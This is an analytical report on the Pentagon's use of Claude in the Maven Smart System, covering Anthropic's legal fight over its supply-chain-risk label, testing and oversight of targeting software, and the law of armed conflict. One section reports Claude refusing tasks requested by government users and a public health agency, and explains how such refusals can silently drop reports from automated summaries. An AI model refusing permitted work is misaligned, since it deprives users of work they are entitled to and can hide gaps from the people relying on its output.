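American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to the San Francisco court's March decision, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Claude became the language model inside MSS. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful use, but Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

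Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither prohibition appears to cover Maven's usual work, in which a person approves each strike. The prohibitions were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

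In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic said that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models might resolve the concern about reliability but not the one about surveillance, because they would make mass surveillance easier.

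The Pentagon's main argument was that a company must not have a veto over lawful military operations. In a court declaration, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Having to call would be a serious handicap during a missile attack. The San Francisco court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage terms.

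Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Still, a commander would understandably worry about a supplier that asks such questions during a war, even if the supplier can't act on the answers.

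### The designation of March 2026

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act instead to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

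Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The air campaign against Iran began a day later, while Central Command was still using Claude.

On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws. In a supporting memo, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct through the press. Yet on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

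### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in San Francisco over one law and in Washington over the other. It won a preliminary ruling in San Francisco in March, and the administration then withdrew the labels that ruling covered, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). On 8 April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation challenged in Washington. The court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

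In the final rulings, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco decided for Anthropic on 27 August, but the D.C. Circuit decided for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September (No. 26-1049).

| | San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the risk require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
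| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Due before the exclusion | Sufficient afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier but had gone far beyond changing suppliers. By the time she ruled, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's public criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

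Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of critical technology. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. The government's concession does not weaken his argument, which does not depend on any hidden access.

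The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Katsas and Rao, relied on a similar point. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its function. The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it had no remote kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes every new version in training and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that are never updated.

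The majority's best argument concerns Anthropic's control over the next version of Claude. The Pentagon can keep an old version for as long as it likes, but that control matters in practice because a model from early 2025 is far behind by late 2026. However, every developer has the same control, including the makers of whatever replaces Claude. Anthropic differed mainly in announcing its limits. A military can plan around an announced limit more easily than a hidden one, although it may still have to decide quickly whether a particular operation counts as "lethal autonomous warfare".

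Judge Henderson dissented. She took "manipulation" to mean deliberate and deceptive subversion, because the law mentions it alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

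National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* goes further, warning that on the majority's reading the government could also designate a cloud company that can cut off customers who don't pay, or a developer that can send out software updates. Palantir supplies new versions of MSS, so the same reasoning could apply to it.

The courts also read the Pentagon's motives differently. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. That makes the contract term a convincing reason for ending the relationship, but a less convincing one for forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, the measure Lin found hardest to reconcile with the law. The courts may therefore disagree partly because they judged different measures. The D.C. Circuit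 said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

### Refusals

Even without a kill switch, a developer can limit what a deployed model does by training it to decline certain requests, and the model keeps that training wherever it runs. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic, by its own account, builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing some tasks. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that these restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. Anthropic later resolved those problems, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), a law firm's commentary critical of the ruling.

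In one such case, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from a civilian public health agency, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, probably because a question about a dangerous virus looks much the same whether a health official or an attacker asks it. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency. Intelligence work has the same difficulty, because analysts have to read and write about bombs, poisons and assassinations.

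A model's refusal is more dangerous in an automated process than in a chat window, where the analyst can see it and read the document herself. In the staged summary of the 10,000 Velmora reports, the program sends the model 200 groups of 50. If the model declines one group and the program moves on, the final summary will omit those 50 reports. The missing reports are unlikely to be a random sample, because a model trained to avoid helping with explosives is more likely to decline a group about ammunition than one about grain prices. The program should therefore count refusals and send the declined reports to a person or another model.

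Testing before deployment catches frequent refusals better than rare ones. Even if 1,000 test prompts produced no refusals, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent, or about 300 refusals a day in a system that handles 100,000 similar prompts daily.

### What replaced Claude

OpenAI agreed to supply the military after the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract, which was worth up to $200 million. Staff now have Grok inside MSS, but the public record does not show whether it replaced Claude for every task, or how the two compare on intelligence reports.

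The Pentagon planned to remove Claude within 180 days. That period ended at the beginning of September, but the work was apparently still going on when the D.C. Circuit ruled, since ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes the decision as letting the Pentagon continue the removal. Changing the model in one program may be quick, but the order covered every Pentagon system and contractors' defence work. A contractor may not know that a program it bought from another company sends text to Claude.

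The government continued some work with Anthropic. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Lin took such work as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The D.C. Circuit considered the cooperation too limited to change its conclusion. The cooperation at least suggests that some officials thought the model too useful to give up.

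The D.C. Circuit's ruling remains in force while Anthropic challenges it. On 13 October, the company asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government.

### Europe and the off switch

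European governments worry more that a supplier will have to obey Washington than that it will act on principles of its own, which is the Pentagon's concern. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* relays an October 2026 interview with Reuters in which Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, said that neither Palantir nor the US government could enter a customer's system remotely and switch it off. Mosley added that Maven can run without any Palantir staff, and that any staff a customer did want would have to be citizens of that country with the necessary security clearance.

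That partly answers Vice Admiral Daum, the German cyber commander who ruled out buying MSS in April. He told the newspaper Handelsblatt that it was unthinkable for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database. If Mosley is right, Germany could have kept those employees out, but it would still have depended on an American company for new versions, which Mosley's assurance does not cover.

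Trouble with Starshield, the military satellite service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has made Europeans more nervous. Ukraine said its terminals had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to use interceptor drones against Russian attacks. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive because the restrictions followed Trump's demand that Ukraine stop attacking Russian refineries. American officials, Ukrainian officials and Musk have given conflicting explanations.

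Starshield is a poor comparison for software that runs on NATO's own computers. A satellite operator provides its service continuously and can restrict it at any time, whereas an installed program keeps running without its developer's permission unless the developer has built in a check. The comparison fits better if the program calls a language model on someone else's servers. Starshield also shows that a supplier can restrict a service without switching it off, for example by limiting where or how fast a terminal may move.

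A customer could test much of Mosley's claim. The simplest test would be to disconnect the system from every outside network for a month and have only the customer's own staff run it. The customer could also set the clocks past the end of the licence to check whether the software stops. To look for hidden connections, the customer would need to record all traffic leaving the system and give its own specialists access to the source code. The specialists should also build the program from that code themselves, to be sure that the code they inspected is the code they are running.

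These tests cannot prove that nothing is hidden in the software, because nobody can read millions of lines of code closely enough, and every new version would need checking again. They also reveal little about the slower pressure the US government could apply by forbidding Palantir to deliver repairs and updates. The software would keep running, but newly discovered security holes would stay open and the system would gradually fail to connect with newer equipment. To prepare for that, a customer needs to be able to switch away from Maven, which requires a complete copy of its data in a format other products can read and an occasional exercise in which staff do a day's work without the system.

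### The shortage of secure computers

The Pentagon's own dependence is greatest in computing power. In September 2026, James Mazol, the deputy under secretary of defense, called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, Harper reported. Industry is short of it too, but the Pentagon needs secure computers and can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres.

Running the models also takes a great deal of computing capacity. Use on the top-secret network averages about 23,000 tokens a second over a day, and is presumably much higher during an attack than at night. A shortage of capacity also makes models harder to replace, because staff have to run the new model alongside the old one to compare them. If the secure computers are full, staff must either shorten the comparison or take capacity from the system's users.

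Mazol's proposed remedy is a programme called AI Arsenal, which was waiting for funding from Congress when he spoke. The government would own the data centres and contractors would run them. He also wants computers in the regions where the military expects to fight, and smaller ones in containers close to the troops. Smaller computers generally have to run smaller models, so a unit that loses its connection might get worse summaries through the same interface, or more of the unlawful recommendations that Li and colleagues found in small models. The software should at least show users which model produced each answer.

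## Testing, law and outside oversight

No government appears to have published a test of how accurately the Maven Smart System finds, summarises or weighs documents. The Pentagon and NATO have rules on AI, and the law of war applies to every commander who uses the software, but officials and diplomats wrote much of this law and policy with weapons in mind.

### What an evaluation would have to measure

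Tests need to cover the search step and the people who use the system, as well as the language model. A model can faithfully summarise everything it receives while the search step leaves out the one report that matters, and a reviewer can ignore a correct warning. Testers therefore need a closed archive for which experts have already worked out the answers, and they need officers to use the system on that archive until they reach a decision. The table lists the main questions, with examples from the invented Velmora reports.

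| Question | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the search find the relevant reports? | Compare its results with a list that experts made by hand | The report on the aid agency is missing |
| Does the summary keep to its sources? | Have experts check a random sample of statements | "Possibly ammunition" becomes "ammunition" |
| Does it show how old the evidence is? | Ask about a site whose records are old or conflict | A description from 2014 looks current |
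| Do small changes alter the answer? | Reword the question or reorder the reports | One wording yields a depot, another a warehouse |
| Do people catch errors? | Give officers outputs with known errors and a deadline | An officer approves the target without opening the old record |
| Can people stop it? | Withdraw a target after other users have received it | Another headquarters still has it on its list |
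| Can an investigator reconstruct the decision? | Give an outsider the logs a month later | Nobody can tell which model wrote the summary |

Some of these questions came up at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, in September 2026. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, wanted tests to cover bias, reliability, civilian protection, realistic time pressure and whether operators can interrupt a system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, pointed out that a small change in a statistical system's input can substantially change its output. He also wanted to know what happens when a system fails in a particular environment. Results from a test on clean English reports in a quiet office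 are a poor guide to how a system will perform on garbled intercepts in a headquarters under attack.

The most useful test would compare officers who have the software with officers who don't. Suppose officers without it overlook a decisive report in 20 percent of tasks, and officers with it in 10 percent. Testers would need about 200 tasks done with the software and 200 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. At an hour per task, ten officers could finish in a 40-hour week. Each officer should do half the tasks with the software and half without, so that a few gifted officers don't skew the result.

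Preparing the archive would take much longer than a week, but testers could reuse it as long as the developers never saw it. They would need to reuse it because a result applies only to the configuration they tested. A new language model, search setting or group of users could change the result.

### Published tests and audits

The obvious US body to run such a test is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which assesses whether military systems work in realistic conditions and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no article on Maven. The office's oversight list had 173 systems on 30 September 2025, and Maven did not appear under its own name.

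That was more than five months before Feinberg ordered officials to make MSS a program of record. A system can join the list because of its cost, strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or the critical combat capability it provides. MSS now seems to qualify on all three grounds. The next annual report, probably in early 2027, should show whether DOT&E has added it.

The report does give the results of such a test for another decision-support system, the Medical Common Operating Picture, which gives commanders and their chief medical officers one view of medical units, supplies and treatment facilities. The Pentagon has fielded the classified version to most combatant commands. DOT&E found it "not operationally effective" because it did not accurately display data from other systems, so users had to open those systems to get correct figures. Units in the field also reported inconsistently,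 which left headquarters with incomplete information. The developers have since added data sources and an unclassified version.

An accurate language model would not have fixed any of these problems. The case also shows why wide deployment should not be treated as evidence of quality. DOT&E could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems in fiscal 2025 and found four effective. From 2016 to 2024, it found 89 of 167 effective. These were mostly aircraft, ships and other equipment, so the figures can't predict how Maven would perform, but they are a good reason to test it.

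Congress can also ask for a report on a particular system. The Senate Appropriations Committee asked for two reports on the Joint Fires Network, the battle management platform that shares a budget figure with MSS. DOT&E delivered them in October 2024 and April 2025. No comparable request for Maven is public.

DOT&E might struggle to take on more work. In 2025 it commented on early drafts of a test plan for other medical software, but a restructuring had left it short of staff, so it neither approved the final plan nor observed the test. It says that assessing AI will require more people with expertise in software integration and data analysis. It can also be slow to report. The medical picture's main test was in November 2023, and the report came out in May 2025.

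The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined four contracts and one cooperative agreement, but not the accuracy of the algorithms. It found that officials had monitored the contracts and the agreement properly but had not written down their procedures, which could cause lapses when staff changed. The Government Accountability Office's 2020 audit of MARS, a database that Maven may draw on, did not examine Maven's output either.

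In May 2026 the inspector general published a review of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme. According to Military Times, the programme had lost staff, its senior steering committee had stopped meeting, and funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm. The loss of funding for the platform may matter most for evaluating AI, because auditors would need well-organised records of civilian harm to compare with records of the software's use.

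NATO has published no accuracy results for MSS NATO either. When SIGNAL Media interviewed the leaders of the team that runs it, eight people were supporting more than 10,000 users, and the leaders planned to double the team. Even sixteen people would have little time for systematic testing while also connecting systems and helping users, and they would be judging their own work.

### NATO's and the Pentagon's own rules

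NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles apply to AI generally, including programs that summarise reports as well as those that steer missiles. In 2022 the allies set up a Data and AI Review Board to put the principles into practice, beginning with a certification standard.

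NATO does not appear to have published any review of MSS NATO by this board. The principles are also hard to enforce without numerical limits for each task. Without them, a supplier could call a tool "reliable" whether 1 percent or 10 percent of its summaries contain an unsupported statement.

The American directive on autonomy, 3000.09, is stricter but narrower. It covers only weapons, and it requires autonomous and semi-autonomous ones to let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If an officer picks a target from a list that Maven produced and orders a missile strike, the weapon complies as long as it leaves her that judgement. The directive does not regulate how Maven produced the list, how long she had to decide, or whether she could see the evidence. Mysyshyn told the Lantos commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the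 control".

In June the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and that deadline has passed. In late November, Banner and Backbone still listed whether the directive should cover decision-support software as an open question.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its procedures around what AI can do now. It also aims to have new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and it created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. A test that takes 18 months to publish would come too late for that schedule. Testing could still fit easily if it consisted of a week of tasks on an archive prepared in advance, which is a reason to build such an archive now.

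Under Feinberg's memo, the CDAO takes over administering MSS from the NGA, so the office whose job is to spread AI through the military will also run the military's main AI platform. In August 2025 the Pentagon had placed the CDAO under its research and engineering chief, Emil Michael. An official promised that the move would add no "additional review layers", according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. This arrangement makes a check by DOT&E, which does not answer to Michael, more valuable.

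The Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). In September, President Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Existing programmes continue, and the office still supports MSS (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). Marine Corps guidance on the new term leaves the rules on responsible use unchanged. Anyone searching official records for military AI now has to use both terms.

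### The law of armed conflict

Commanders must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets. They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take all feasible precautions to verify a target, and cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson notes that the duties to verify and to suspend belong to customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty containing those duties.

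None of these rules mentions software. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but otherwise sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process a military may use AI. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," which may be accurate but does not establish how good those decisions are.

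The Pentagon's Law of War Manual takes the same view of who is responsible. In passages quoted in Banner and Backbone, the manual states that the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons", and that a weapon need not itself determine whether its target is military. It adds that a person's precautions may matter more when a weapon has more sophisticated autonomous functions. These passages concern weapons, but their reasoning extends to Maven's recommendations, because the officer who approves one has seen less of the evidence herself.

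Much then depends on what is feasible, which roughly means practicable in the circumstances. At Velmora, the description "ammunition depot" dates from 2014. If the officer can see that date with one click, it is hard to argue that checking it was not feasible. If the contrary report is in an unconnected tool that she has never heard of, she has a much better excuse, though the state that failed to connect the tool may not. Software can therefore raise the legal standard by making a check easy, or weaken a commander's responsibility in practice by hiding the reason for doubt.

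A mobile launcher may leave in minutes, which limits what anyone can check. A building stays where it is, so a commander who gives a reviewer 72 seconds to assess one usually does so by choice.

Some of what the law requires people to judge never gets into a database. The Lantos hearing opened with the case of Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. He came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An analyst working from a detection labelled "armed vehicle" would not have seen the man's face. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the commission that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, which would help commanders meet their duty to take precautions.

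States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review every new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States has not joined, but it reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. It is unclear whether these reviews must cover decision-support software. A map display is hardly a weapon, but a program that ranks targets and proposes a missile for each could reasonably count as part of a method of warfare. Even then, a single review before purchase would soon be out of date if the military changed the program's model every few months. States can still review such software voluntarily and repeat the review after major changes.

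The EU's AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not fill this gap in Europe. The exemption depends on how a system is used, not on who supplies it, so the Act could apply if a police force bought similar software to search its case files. A European defence ministry could still copy the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as automatic logs and technical documentation, into its own contracts.

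### The Geneva talks and the United Nations

States have spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The latest week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. More than 100 states wanted a new law, but the convention works by consensus, and Russian objections blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Banner and Backbone reports that the United States and Israel also opposed one, and that, according to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye resisted too. The parties agreed instead to keep working by consensus towards a 2028 text that may not be legally binding.

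The United States and other major military powers argue that existing law is sufficient. Bonnie Docherty, an arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, said that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months and dismissed an American proposal to allow five years just to settle the mandate.

An agreement in Geneva would probably have changed little for Maven. The UN's working definition covers a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. MSS falls outside that definition because it recommends targets and a person approves them. A treaty could still affect decision support indirectly if it defined meaningful human control over weapons, because militaries and courts might apply the same standard to a person who approves targets from a list.

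In December 2024 the UN General Assembly separately adopted a resolution on the wider subject of AI in the military domain, and asked the secretary-general to collect states' and organisations' views. In its 2025 reply, the Red Cross warned about a "human rubber stamp" and recommended reviewing operations afterwards, and retesting or suspending a system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or compliance with the law. These recommendations fit decision support much better than the Geneva definition does, but neither they nor the resolution is binding.

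### Congress

The most direct attempt to close the gap in the Pentagon's directive is in the annual defence policy bill. In May, the House Armed Services Committee's technology subcommittee prepared text for the bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, with three relevant sections.

Section 1513 would require the Pentagon to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force. The updated policies would very probably apply to MSS. They would have to set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement, auditability and rapid retesting, according to the level of risk, but the Pentagon would write those requirements itself. The committee's summary includes no maximum error rate or minimum time for review.

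Section 1501 would create a programme to report, track and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to use in operations. Its value would depend on what counts as an incident. If a summary leaves out the aid agency at Velmora and an officer notices before the strike, nobody is harmed, but developers still need to hear about that kind of error. Section 1512, by contrast, would have the CDAO create a framework for getting new models onto the Pentagon's platforms quickly, though the framework would also have to cover security and governance.

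The committees reported their bills, H. R. 8800 (2026) in the House and S. 4784 (2026) in the Senate, to the full chambers on 15 June. As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version and could change or drop any of these sections. Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

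In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the steps that members of Congress have taken but find important gaps in the protection of civilians. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting. More than 120 House Democrats asked about this after the Minab strike, but a letter from the minority party doesn't compel an answer. A committee chair can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, so the change in party control may matter more than any single provision.

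Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA made a more modest proposal at the Lantos hearing. The Pentagon already has to report to Congress every year on civilian casualties, and she wants those reports to include whether AI was involved. A yes or no would soon be uninformative, because almost every target may pass through Maven in some form. A record of what the software did would be more useful, for example whether it detected the object, summarised the intelligence or ranked the target.

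### Secrecy, speed and disclosure

Militaries have good reasons to keep some test results secret. If the Pentagon revealed that a model often misses lorries under trees or misreads a certain dialect, an enemy would exploit those weaknesses. A list of the documents behind a recommendation could expose an informant. Knowing how many targets a headquarters can review in an hour would help an enemy overwhelm it with decoys.

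These reasons don't justify publishing nothing. DOT&E publishes findings even on the highly sensitive system that generates and distributes the military's encryption keys. It reported that one release, tested in late 2024 and early 2025, was effective with one exception but not suitable for operational use, partly because of problems with support and training. The details are in a classified report. The Pentagon could likewise publish who tested Maven, when, on what kinds of task and whether it met the required standard, while inspectors and members of Congress with clearances read the rest.

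The case for speed is that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has the advantage. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that AI is "exponentially increasing" the pace at which commanders must do this. Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke of NATO's Maven task force wants machines to exchange data directly, with people involved only when necessary, because some of the world's most experienced soldiers now serve in hostile countries. An army that studies every recommendation for an hour may lose people to a missile it could have destroyed. But Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer on the staff of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, compared the current approach to sprinting with scissors.

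The need for speed is a serious objection to long checks before a strike, but a weak one to keeping logs. Software can record which documents it retrieved, which model wrote the summary, what the reviewer opened and when she decided, without taking any of her time. The logs would also be easy to store. The 1.5 billion words that models in MSS process daily on the top-secret network come to about 9 gigabytes of text, or a little over 3 terabytes a year, which fits on one hard drive. The main drawback is security, because the log would gather many secrets in one place.

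The Pentagon seems to have kept inadequate records before. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. If that was true, no later investigation could assess the software's part in those deaths. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the Lantos commission that the public has often learned about military AI from reporters and whistleblowers.

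Chapa warned that some AI systems are hard to audit afterwards, because a log of inputs and outputs does not show why a model produced an answer. An investigator could still rerun the same version of the model on the same documents, but with the date of the 2014 record made more prominent, to see whether the answer changes. This requires the military to keep old versions of the models as well as the logs.

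Hudson wants to go further than records with a "civilian stop rule", which the House bill does not contain. Under this rule, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review, and a public account of the system's role. He borrows the idea from software companies, some of which stop releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level.

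Suspending all of Maven during a war would send staff back to older tools and the same outdated databases, which might endanger more civilians. This would be less of a problem if a suspension applied only to the function in doubt. A headquarters could, for instance, stop accepting ranked targets but keep the map, the search tool and the warnings about old records. An enemy could also invent casualties to trigger a suspension, though Hudson's requirement of credible evidence partly addresses this risk.
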